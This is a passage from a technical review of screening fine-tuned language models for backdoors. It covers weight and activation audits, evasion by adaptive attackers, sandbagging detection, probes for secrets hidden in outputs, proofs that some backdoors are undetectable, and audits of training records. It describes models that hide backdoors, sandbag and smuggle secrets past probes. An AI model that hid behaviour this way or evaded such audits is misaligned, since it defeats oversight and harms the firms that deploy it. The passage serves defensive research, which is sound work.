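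They call the classifier robust because of those losses, but the losses are averages, so that conclusion needs some caution. In the two settings where every adapter passed, the backdoors still worked on 41% and 46% of triggered inputs on average. The standard deviation in the second case was 0.48, nearly the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average. If it measures the spread across adapters, as it appears to, some adapters lost the backdoor while others kept almost all of it, and an attacker would upload one that kept it.

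Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but they worry that such an attacker could spread a malicious change more thinly so that it no longer stands out. They expect this to weaken the backdoor but did not measure how much.

Results from TrojAI, a US government programme in which research teams looked for backdoors that the organisers had planted in models, suggest that the concern is serious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and became much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor were statistically insignificant. If a model's size can hide a backdoor by accident, an attacker may be able to do so deliberately.

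Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own auditing agent and failed, but they still expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed by using data that the agent misunderstands or finds misleading. Their caution seems right, since the attempts may have failed because the agent is strong or because the effort was fairly brief.

### An audit that its author defeated

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an audit for "abliterated" models fails. These are models whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. The audit combines two signals, both of which require a trusted reference model for comparison.

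The first signal comes from running the models. A model that refuses harmful requests has different average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference lies largely along one direction. Hurtado measures this gap in both models and takes the ratio:

ρ = gap in the suspect model / gap in the reference model

The ratio is near 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear. The second signal, E, is the concentration of ΔW, in its squared form, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. The audit converts each signal to standard deviations from its average, written z, and adds them:

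score = z(−ρ) + z(E)

On 57 uncensored models and 37 benign ones, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the activation signal and 0.90 for the weight signal. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 93% of the uncensored models and 14% of the benign ones. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the rates were 90% and 11%. On a platform with 10,000 benign models, the score would flag more than 1,000 of them, so it is a way to choose which models to review, as Hurtado intends.

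Hurtado's own attacks then defeated it. The audit still works after an honest mistake about which clean model is the right reference, but it fails if a dishonest uploader can choose the reference. A platform therefore has to get the reference from the original publisher in a form it can verify.

The other failure occurs even with a good reference. A small model that Hurtado trained to pass the audit still gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts. Six ordinary fine-tunes kept a high weight signal even as they lost their refusals, so evasion seems to take deliberate effort. The demonstration covers one model family at one size, so it shows that evasion is possible but not how hard it would be on a much larger model. Hurtado concludes that an audit can be effective for triage without being tamper-proof.

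### The dispute over introspection adapters

Merrill and a co-author report that someone who controls the released weights can stop an introspection adapter from getting the suspect model to describe what it has learned, without changing the model's own outputs.

Merrill and the co-author raised this with Keshav Shenoy, who led the work on introspection adapters, and found that the two teams had assumed different attackers. Shenoy's team had assumed a data-side attacker and a trusted provider that runs the training, so the attacker has no access to the weights and can't make the change. Merrill and the co-author had assumed a weight-side attacker.

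The silencing result doesn't undermine the test on encoded training data by Shenoy and colleagues, because that test involved a data-side attacker. But Shenoy and colleagues also published their adapters, so a firm could easily run one on a downloaded model. A report of a harmful habit would still be a reason to investigate, but the firm would learn very little from the lack of one, because a competent attacker could have arranged it.

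The trusted provider isn't fully safe either. An attacker who supplies training data could choose it with the adapter in mind, and the dispute doesn't settle how well the adapter would work against such data.

Merrill and the co-author suspect that the problem extends to other audits of a model's internals, and that an audit may fail whenever the defender calibrates it on one model and applies it to another that the attacker has had a chance to alter. A defender can avoid part of the problem by fitting the detector to the suspect model after it arrives, but the attacker may have prepared for that too.

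### Secret and held-out detectors

Keeping a screen secret is of limited use if its training data and design are public, as Sun and colleagues' tests with a copied classifier showed. Private data and an unpublished design might protect it better, but that would need a separate test.

The defender could also choose the methods after the attacker has finished. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes such a contest, in which a red team built models that hid their abilities and a blue team tried to identify them under time pressure. The blue team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it was allowed to train them. If each verdict was a choice between two options, guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Several methods produced false positives because some models had harmless oddities.

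Training on a single correct demonstration from the right kind of task was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because a model that isn't sandbagging may also improve a lot.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tests held-out detectors more directly. It studies fine-tuned models that take a secret from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking answers. A bank might run such a model on its own machines, believing that its data can't leave, while the model leaks the data through text that the bank publishes.

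The detector places known secrets in test prompts and trains a probe to recover them from the model's activations. If the probe recovers much more from the fine-tune than from the base model, the fine-tune is suspect. In a test on five fine-tunes that had not been prepared to evade the detector, a linear probe and a small neural network each caught four, and together they caught all five.

Westphal and colleagues then made evasive versions of the five models, preparing them only against linear probes. The neural network also missed all five, and they still transmitted the complete secret 58% to 79% of the time. Switching to a type of detector the attacker had not prepared for gave no protection here.

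The detection rule was strict, though. To keep false alarms low, it flagged a model only if the probe's score exceeded the base model's normal range at every layer examined. A rule that required fewer layers might have caught some of the evasive models, but it might also have flagged more benign ones. How many more can't be estimated from the study, because the normal range came from rerunning the test on the base model and not on benign fine-tunes.

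Changing the test prompts worked better than changing the probe. Ordinary prompts vary in wording as well as in subject, and Westphal and colleagues argue that an evasive model needs the variation in wording to disguise the secret. They replaced these prompts, in steps, with requests that followed one sentence template and differed only in topic. As the share of template prompts rose, the evasive models became distinguishable from their base models, and both types of probe detected all five. The models still leaked secrets accurately on the template prompts.

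The result is encouraging, particularly because the idea came from a theory of how the evasion worked, but the attackers had not prepared for the template. The accompanying proof shows that, under its assumptions, a model that keeps leaking can't look exactly like the base model once the variation is small enough. It doesn't guarantee that a probe can detect the difference. The defender also has to know what kind of secret to look for. The probes use activations, so none of this directly helps a screen that uses only weights.

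The defender still has one advantage, because screens can keep improving after an adapter is published, while the adapter itself stays fixed. A hub could rescan its old files whenever a better screen appears, though this wouldn't help a firm that had already installed the adapter.

### Combining detectors and raising the attacker's costs

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because no single safeguard was sufficient in TrojAI. Combining detectors helps against attackers who haven't prepared. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both.

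An adaptive attacker looks for cases that both screens miss, so the screens' misses are no longer independent. Hurtado's two signals failed together, as did the two probes in the study of hidden payloads. Adding a screen at the same threshold can't lower the worst-case detection rate, but it can raise the false positive rate. Two screens that each flag 1% of benign fine-tunes may together flag up to 2%, so a defender who can tolerate only 1% has to make at least one of them less sensitive.

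Combining screens probably works best if each one forces the attacker to solve a different problem. In TrojAI, arguably the most successful method as models grew was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates a backdoor. However, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many possible text inputs.

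Even an imperfect screen may be worthwhile if evading it makes the model much less capable. The measured losses vary a good deal, and some are small. Hurtado's evasive model scored 58% on a general-knowledge test and 51% on a maths test, compared with 59% and 57% for the base model. In the hidden-payload study, the evasive models scored 1.3 to 8.3 points below their base models on average over six benchmarks. Most of that loss came from teaching the models to leak secrets, and evading the probes added only 0.3 to 1.9 points.

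An average can hide a loss that a customer would notice. One of those models, based on Ministral 8B, fell from 79% to 60% on maths problems. But an attacker can choose a base model that loses less performance, or offer the fine-tune for a job that needs no maths. Developers who claim that evasion degrades a model too much to be worthwhile should therefore report the smallest loss among the successful evasions they found, along with the average.

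### What a sound test has to state

A claim that a screen is robust means little unless its developers state when the attacker acts, what the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows. The studies above differ on all three, so their results are hard to compare directly.

| Screen | When the attacker acts | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Sun and colleagues | Before upload | Adapter weights | Training data and settings of the classifier |
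| Weight statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Before upload | Adapter weights | Assumed not to adapt to the screen |
| Agent of Egler and colleagues | Before training | Training data | The agent's design, since its developers made the attempts |
| Two-signal audit of Hurtado | Before the audit | Model weights and, in one test, the reference | How the score works |
| Introspection adapter, as Shenoy's team intended it | Before training | Training data | No test against an attacker who prepares for the adapter |
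| Introspection adapter, as Merrill and a co-author tested it | After training and before the audit | Released weights | How the adapter works |
| Probes of Westphal and colleagues | Before deployment | Model weights, through training | One of the two probe types, but not the template prompts |

Timing matters beyond the moment of upload. If a defender calibrates a detector on one copy of a model and audits another, evaluators have to state who could have altered the weights in between and who supplies the reference model.

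An attacker might have read the paper describing the screen, have a copy of the screen trained on similar data, or be able to submit files to the real screen and see its verdicts. The chance of success differs in each case, and results should include the number of files submitted.

The developers should set the screen's threshold for a chosen false positive rate on benign fine-tunes before the attack begins, and then leave it unchanged. They also need to measure harmful behaviour in each fine-tune that passes. Otherwise, the screen could be marked down for passing a fine-tune whose backdoor no longer works, or overrated because an average hides the few backdoors that still work.

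## Mathematical results on whether hidden behaviour can be detected from weights

An experiment can show that one screen missed one fine-tune, but not that every screen would miss it. Mathematicians have proved such results about every screen for some models and attackers. The relevance of these results to fine-tuned language models depends mostly on whether those models and their attackers meet the conditions of the proofs.

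### The total variation bound

Suppose the weights of benign fine-tunes come from a probability distribution P and those of malicious fine-tunes from a distribution Q. Any weight screen divides all possible weights into those it flags and those it passes. If S is the set it flags, then its false positive rate F and detection rate D are

F = P(S) and D = Q(S)

The total variation distance δ between P and Q is the largest gap in probability that any set at all can produce:

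δ = max |Q(S) − P(S)|, taken over every set S

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same weights. The screen's own set can't have a larger gap than the maximum, so D − F ≤ δ, or

D ≤ F + δ

The proof makes no assumption about the screen's design or how long it runs. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a randomised screen is an average of fixed screens, and each of them obeys the bound.

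With δ = 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 6%. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tunes are malicious, the best possible screen would catch 0.6 of them on average and flag about 100 benign ones.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) express the same limit as an error rate in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. If half of the models are backdoored, any detector is wrong at least ½ − δ/2 of the time, which is 47.5% for δ = 0.05. The Neyman–Pearson test reaches this limit by flagging whatever is more probable under Q than under P, but a defender has to know both distributions to run it.

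At low false positive rates, even the best test can fall well short of the bound. Suppose a screen uses one normally distributed statistic, and a backdoor shifts its mean without changing its spread.

| Shift, in standard deviations | δ | Bound on detection at 1% false positives | Best detection possible at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 11% | 1.9% |
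| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |

The second and fourth rows roughly match the shifts Travis Lelle measured for the best weight statistic on a larger and a smaller Qwen model. If that statistic were normally distributed, a screen based on it would be excellent on the smaller model and nearly useless on the larger one.

A poor result for one statistic does not prove that δ is small, though. The bound concerns the complete weights, and summarising them can bring the two distributions closer together but never further apart. A good result is more informative, because δ is at least D − F. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separated their test adapters without error, which is good evidence that δ was large for those adapters. But the attacker chooses Q, so δ may be smaller for the next attack.

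An attacker can make δ small only if benign fine-tunes often have the same property as malicious ones. If every malicious fine-tune does something that no benign fine-tune does, the two groups never share the same weights, and δ is exactly 1. An auditor with unlimited time could then tell them apart by running each model on every possible input. Lost refusals may be a shared property, because innocent customers also produce models that have lost some of their refusals. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) claims a very small δ for certain deep networks with a fixed random first layer, where honestly trained networks have the same hidden weakness and only the attacker knows where to find it.

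For a typical backdoor, an auditor doesn't have time to test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, and testing a million of them per second would take about 10 billion years.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have long worked with distributions that differ greatly but that no practical test can distinguish. For example, a program can stretch a secret 128-bit key into 256 random-looking bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is almost 1, and the bound allows near-perfect detection. A test could try every key and check whether one produces the string, but that would take far too long, and for a well-designed program nobody knows a practical shortcut.

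Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, brought this idea to machine learning. They call two families of distributions computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test T satisfies

| Pr[T flags a sample from Qₙ] − Pr[T flags a sample from Pₙ] | ≤ ν(n)

Here n measures the size of the problem. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and ν(n) is negligible, which means that it eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n. The left side is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so for efficient screens the earlier bound becomes

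D ≤ F + ν(n)

This holds even if δ is 1. However, the guarantee assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved any of the assumptions used here. It also concerns what happens as n grows, so it does not establish how much computing would be enough to detect a backdoor in an adapter of a given size.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues study a setting in which a client pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer returns a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest trainer's models from those of a specified honest training procedure.

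Undetectability has two main versions. In the black-box version, the test can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but has no access to its internals. In the white-box version, the test receives a complete description of the model, including every weight.

| Theorem | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
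| White-box, cosine networks | One hidden layer, with random first-layer weights that training leaves alone | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box, ReLU networks | One hidden layer, with random first-layer weights that training leaves alone | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography needs such functions, so this is about as weak an assumption as a cryptographer can make. Lattice problems include finding very short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and they underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In the planted clique problem, you have to tell a random network of acquaintances from one in which somebody has secretly added a group of people who all know each other. (Cosine and ReLU are the functions that the hidden layers apply.)

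The black-box theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient audit of inputs and outputs can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model itself may be able to tell that this backdoor is there, but that person still can't efficiently find an input that triggers it. An auditor using the reporting adapters of Goel and colleagues could be in a similar position, since the adapters identified a fine-tune's hidden topic but never recovered the code that triggered it.

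The white-box theorems are more relevant to weight screens. They show that a test with access to all the weights and the training data may still do at most negligibly better than guessing. This holds even when the dishonest trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and controls only its random numbers.

Their main restriction is the random first layer. Honest first-layer weights in these networks are independent draws from a known distribution, which gives an exact P for the proof's comparison. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that nobody has such a formula for pre-trained models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept because practitioners normally train the weights after initialising them at random.

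The key in the cosine networks may also give an attacker less of an advantage than it appears to. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the model than the key provides. The theorem about hiding the backdoor is still valid, but it does not establish that the key gives the attacker any special power.

Later work covers more realistic models. Choudhary and colleagues claim white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, relative to a set of clean reference models they define themselves. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method is still far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models in that result must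 contain obfuscated programs.

### A defender who also sees the input

A defender who can't judge a model from its weights may still be able to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility through a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
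2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function, as in a white-box test. The class is defendable if a defender can win with high probability whatever the attacker does.

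For example, take a class of functions on 1,024 equally likely inputs, where each function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. Suppose the attacker's original function outputs 1 on input 7, and input 500 is drawn as the trigger. The original outputs 0 on input 500, so the backdoored function must output 1 there and therefore 0 everywhere else. The two functions differ on inputs 7 and 500, so ε must be at least 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

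The defender can flag the function whenever it answers 1 on the input supplied. The original function answers 1 on a random input one time in 1,024, so the false positive rate is about 0.1%. The backdoored function answers 1 on its trigger unless the game draws input 7, which also happens one time in 1,024, so the detection rate is about 99.9%.

If the defender is not told the input and has only a function that answers 1 on input 500, they cannot tell whether it is an original or a backdoored version of another function. When the attacker picks the original at random, original and backdoored functions have exactly the same distribution. In this class, δ is therefore 0 for a defender who sees only the function, and no screen can do better than D = F.

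The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew the trigger was 500 before choosing the original function, they could pick an original that answers 1 on 500 and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other input. The defender would nearly always see a function that answers 0 on the input supplied, whether or not it was backdoored, and could barely do better than guessing at random.

### Defence compared with learning

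For a defender with unlimited computing, Christiano and colleagues find the best chance of winning almost exactly. It depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the example d is 1, because a function can give either answer on any one input, but no function answers 1 on two inputs. The best chance of winning is

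max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The defender can win nearly every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. VC dimension also determines how many examples someone needs in order to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defence is as hard as learning.

The defender records the suspect function's answers on a sample of random inputs and learns from them to predict its answer on the supplied input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. A rare backdoor will probably not affect the samples, so the vote should give the original function's answer. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the constants in the proof sketch give the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning.

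Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it makes an unknown trigger harder for an auditor to find. But the method is far from practical. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of adjustable weights, so for an adapter with 10 million weights, ε might have to be well below one in 10 million. The prediction method in the general proof also takes exponential time.

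When computation is limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently. If an algorithm can quickly learn a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, a defender can use it in the same voting scheme. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, in a model where every program can consult a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that similar classes exist in ordinary computing.

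Decision trees are a more natural example of defence that takes less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about its input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If a tree never repeats a question along a path, a leaf 20 questions deep receives one random input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A tree with at most 1,000 leaves therefore sends fewer than 0.1% of random inputs to leaves that deep.

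Suppose the original tree reaches its answer on the trigger after a questions and the backdoored tree after b. The two trees then disagree on every input that gives the same replies as the trigger to those a + b questions, and such inputs make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, then a + b must be at least 40. The original tree will almost certainly need fewer than 20 questions for a random trigger, so the backdoored tree must need more than 20. A defender who flags anything that takes 20 or more questions will have error rates below 0.1% in both directions, and only has to run the tree once.

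This defence examines how the function reached its answer, much as activation monitors do in language models, but this defence has a proof that it works. Nobody knows of an equally simple measure of "depth" for a language model that an attacker would have to increase.

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for a class as rich as polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Under those assumptions, an attacker can make the backdoored circuit so hard to read that an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

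They leave open whether the result extends to shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. This could matter for language models, which compute each new token in a fixed number of layers. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their proof, but an attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't have to rely on ordinary training.

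### How far the theorems reach fine-tunes

A defender usually knows the base model and can therefore compute the weight change ΔW, which rules out some ways of hiding a behaviour. In the white-box theorems, the attacker can choose random weights, and in the black-box theorem, the attacker can change the network's structure. A weight-side attacker who uploads an adapter can't choose the base model's original random weights or add layers to it. None of these theorems, as stated, covers LoRA training on a fixed public model.

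A defender who knows the base model still has to distinguish malicious changes from benign ones. In the game with 1,024 inputs, a defender who had the original function could compare it with the suspect one and detect any change. Benign fine-tunes also differ from their base models, so comparing a fine-tune with its base shows only that somebody trained it. The relevant P is the distribution of benign weight changes to that base model, and Q is the distribution of malicious ones.

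Low rank helps the defender somewhat, because an adapter gives the attacker fewer numbers to work with, but an attacker can hide something in any number of dimensions. In the normal-distribution example above, P and Q are distributions over a single number, and δ can still be 0.05 or less.

The computational theorems might be more sensitive to size. The hard problems they rely on become harder as n grows, so if an adapter is small enough, a computer might be able to solve them. The theorems don't specify how small that is. A platform could also refuse adapters above a certain rank, though this would restrict honest users too, and the theorems don't show that the remaining adapters would be safe.

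The largest gap between the theorems and practice is probably that the benign distribution P is unknown in practice. The definition of random-feature networks includes P, but on a public hub P is the distribution of whatever models honest people upload, and it changes when a new training method becomes popular. Nobody can calculate δ for such a population, and the defender cannot run the Neyman–Pearson test because they know neither P nor Q.

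Pichler and colleagues show that not knowing the attack is a problem even for a defender who knows the clean data distribution perfectly. In their setting, an attacker replaces some of N training examples with examples from another distribution. They require this other distribution to be at total variation distance at least 1 − β from the clean one, so that the backdoored examples are clearly different. Suppose a detector has to keep its error rate below α against every clean distribution and every such attack. If the number of possible examples, |X|, is very large, the detector then needs roughly

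N ≥ √(β |X| ln(1/2α))

A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible values. With α and β both at 0.1, N would have to exceed 10²³⁴. A universal detector, one that assumes nothing about the attack, is therefore infeasible for language models. For every proposed detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it.

This result concerns the worst combination, in which the clean data may look nothing like the data that real customers use. Pichler and colleagues add that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a detector has to build in assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. A screen trained on labelled backdoors makes such assumptions, and an informed attacker can try to violate them, as the tests with adaptive attackers showed.

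A provider that trains the model itself has two advantages. It chooses the random numbers, which are the only thing the attacker controls in the white-box theorems, and it has the training file. The weights are computed from the file, so they can't contain more evidence of the attack than the file does, at least for a defender with unlimited computing power. Based on known attacks, Goldwasser and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that attacks through training data are generally not white-box undetectable, because they tend to leave traces that existing methods can find.

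The file may contain little evidence, however. If an attacker replaces a fraction γ of N independent examples, Pichler and colleagues' results imply that

δ ≤ γN × (distance between a malicious example and a clean one)

The distance in brackets is again total variation. Suppose 10 examples in a file of 1,000 are malicious, and their distribution is 0.005 from the clean one. Then δ is at most 0.05, and no screen of the file or the weights can detect more than 6% of such attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. For openly harmful examples the distance is close to 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on detection. It is also unclear whether an attacker could teach a useful backdoor with examples so close to ordinary ones.

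### Whether the theorems settle the question

These results support a strong argument for pessimism about detection. The white-box theorems already hold for networks with one hidden layer, and it would be surprising if language models, which are much larger and more flexible, were easier to inspect. The defender in those theorems has all the weights and the training data, which is more than a firm gets when it downloads an adapter. The assumptions are also widely trusted, because a screen that could find the lattice-based backdoor could be used to solve problems that cryptographers rely on being hard to protect communications.

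The pessimist can add that the 2022 proof covered shallow networks with random features, but by 2026 researchers were claiming similar guarantees for pre-trained image classifiers and some deep networks. On this view, someone will eventually prove the missing theorem for fine-tuned language models, and a sensible firm should act as though it already existed. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude much the same about classifiers, arguing that anyone who uses one from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They therefore suggest looking for ways to remove a backdoor without finding it.

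Every guarantee that a backdoor is "undetectable" is relative to a particular set of clean models. A screen that flags both the malicious models and these clean ones has a high false positive rate in the theorem, but it may have a low one on a real hub if honest users never upload models like the clean ones in the proof. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their choice of clean models does not weaken the result, since a sound detector should pass every harmless model. That is right for a detector that claims to recognise backdoors. But a hub could reject anything unlike the output of ordinary training software, even if that excluded some harmless models, and the theorem does not show that such a screen would fail.

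Larger models give an attacker more possibilities, but that does not guarantee that a backdoor can be hidden. An undetectable backdoor has to resemble what honest people produce, and ordinary training might leave regularities that are hard to imitate while adding a new behaviour, though nobody has proved that it does. The classifier theorems also concern reversing or redirecting an answer, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a language model may want it to write plausible insecure code for one client and act normally with everyone else. Fitting that behaviour into a small adapter on a fixed base model, without leaving evidence, is harder than any task covered by the theorems for image classifiers or random-feature networks.

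No one has proved that a weight screen detects every backdoor in a realistic class of fine-tunes, and the theorems give good reason to doubt that anyone will find an efficient screen with this guarantee for unrestricted uploads. The theorems don't predict detection rates in practice. A screen could catch 5% or 95% of the malicious adapters on a hub, depending on who makes them and how.

### Why "some backdoors are undetectable" does not mean all are

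A white-box theorem states that there is a way of making backdoors that defeats every efficient test. The stronger claim that every way of making backdoors defeats every efficient test is false, since several screens in the earlier experiments separated particular kinds of backdoored adapters from benign ones. Similarly, people still send messages in weak ciphers that others read, even though strong ciphers exist.

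Suppose that 7 of the 10 malicious fine-tunes in a group of 10,000 come from careless attackers, and a screen detects 90% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. The other 3 have backdoors that are undetectable in the white-box sense, so the screen flags them no more often than benign fine-tunes, or 1% of the time. On average it catches

7 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.01 = 6.33

The screen detects about 63% of the malicious fine-tunes overall, even though no efficient screen can detect 3 of the 10. Among the fine-tunes that pass, the malicious share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700. A screen that caught every careless attacker would lower it to about 1 in 3,300, and no efficient screen could do much better at the same false positive rate.

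If attackers learn that a hub runs the screen and the undetectable method becomes easy to use, most of them may switch to it, and the detection rate would then fall towards 1%. At present, the constructions behind the white-box theorems require cryptographic expertise and do not directly apply to adapters, so a careless attacker is unlikely to use one. A state intelligence service trying to compromise one important customer might do so, and a clean result from a weight screen would therefore give that customer only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

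## Training records and model repair as additions to inspection

A defender can also rely less on recognising bad weights. They can check where the weights came from, or alter the model so that hidden behaviour stops working, whether or not anyone has found it.

### Checking a declared training run

A firm that downloads an adapter has only the uploader's description of how it was made. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for an outsider to check such a description. The developer hands over a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The auditor then has to decide whether training on that data really produced those weights:

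1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the released model.
2. Compute a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the dataset and use it to derive the run's random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. Confirm that the first checkpoint matches those starting weights.
4. For each segment between two checkpoints, sample about 1% of the examples and test whether the model had just trained on them.
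5. Look for segments where the weights moved unusually far or the error on held-out data jumped.
6. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints.

Deriving the seed from the data makes it hard to invent an innocent dataset afterwards, because changing even one character in one example changes the training order, which would then no longer match the checkpoints.

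The test on sampled examples works because a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Loss is the model's prediction error, so M is high if the model predicts d better than similar text it has never seen. In training runs of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, M was typically highest just after the model trained on d, then fell. Checkpoints that did not come from real training lacked this pattern.

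Retraining never reproduces a checkpoint exactly, because hardware adds small numerical differences. The auditor therefore divides the distance between the retrained and recorded weights by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is below a set tolerance.

The sampling tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. They need four 1% samples, and running the model on an example takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so retraining just one adds another 5.6%.

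The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics, not proofs, and acknowledge that the procedure can miss small additions to the data or small edits to the weights, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

That gap matters a great deal for fine-tunes, since 10 examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But fine-tunes are also much cheaper to repeat than large models trained from scratch, which are impractical to retrain in full. The average fine-tune in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120, so an auditor could afford to replay every segment of such a run, starting from the public base model. Any undisclosed training would then have to be small enough to pass as hardware noise. It is unclear how small that is for a LoRA adapter, because the 2023 experiments did not cover fine-tuning.

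### Records for outsourced fine-tuning

The more recent *ReplayAudit* (2026) deals with fine-tuning directly. A client supplies the data and the training instructions, an untrusted provider runs the training, and an auditor replays selected parts. Along with the adapter's weights, the provider has to save the optimiser's two running averages for every weight, the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of this additional information is missing, the replay may differ from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible.

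The storage is manageable for an adapter. Ten million weights at four bytes each take 40 megabytes and the running averages take another 80, so 100 checkpoints need about 12 gigabytes.

The provider also has to commit to its checkpoints before it learns which ones the auditor will replay. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the saved states after training, and the auditor then samples intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer publish a hash after each pass through the data, then draws segments using random numbers generated only after the hash is published. The trainer can delete the segments that were not drawn, which saves space but rules out a full replay later.

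Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating. Replaying five of 100 segments at random would expose a provider that tampered with half of them about 97% of the time, but would expose one that tampered with a single segment 5% of the time.

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both the sampling and the disclosure. It lets a reader verify that someone carried out a calculation correctly without seeing the private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder for training than for running a model, because training is long, often random, and carries information from each step to the next. Even so, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving LoRA training at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, with a final proof that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore need roughly five to nine hours of proving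 if the steps ran one after another. The trainer does nearly all of this computation, which suits a firm that checks many adapters.

### What a verified record leaves open

A verified record shows which data the trainer used, but not whether the data were harmless. If a customer uploads a harmful file and the provider trains on it faithfully, the record will pass every check. It will also pass if the file contains the number sequences used in subliminal learning. The record also does not reveal harmful behaviour that was already in the base model.

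Proofs that keep the data private make this limitation worse, because the buyer can't read the file. The survey describes ZkAudit, which lets an auditor request a chosen calculation on the hidden data. That calculation could in principle be a data screen, but the screen would still miss whatever it normally misses. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset held by a recognised authority, so the buyer has to trust the authority's judgment of the data.

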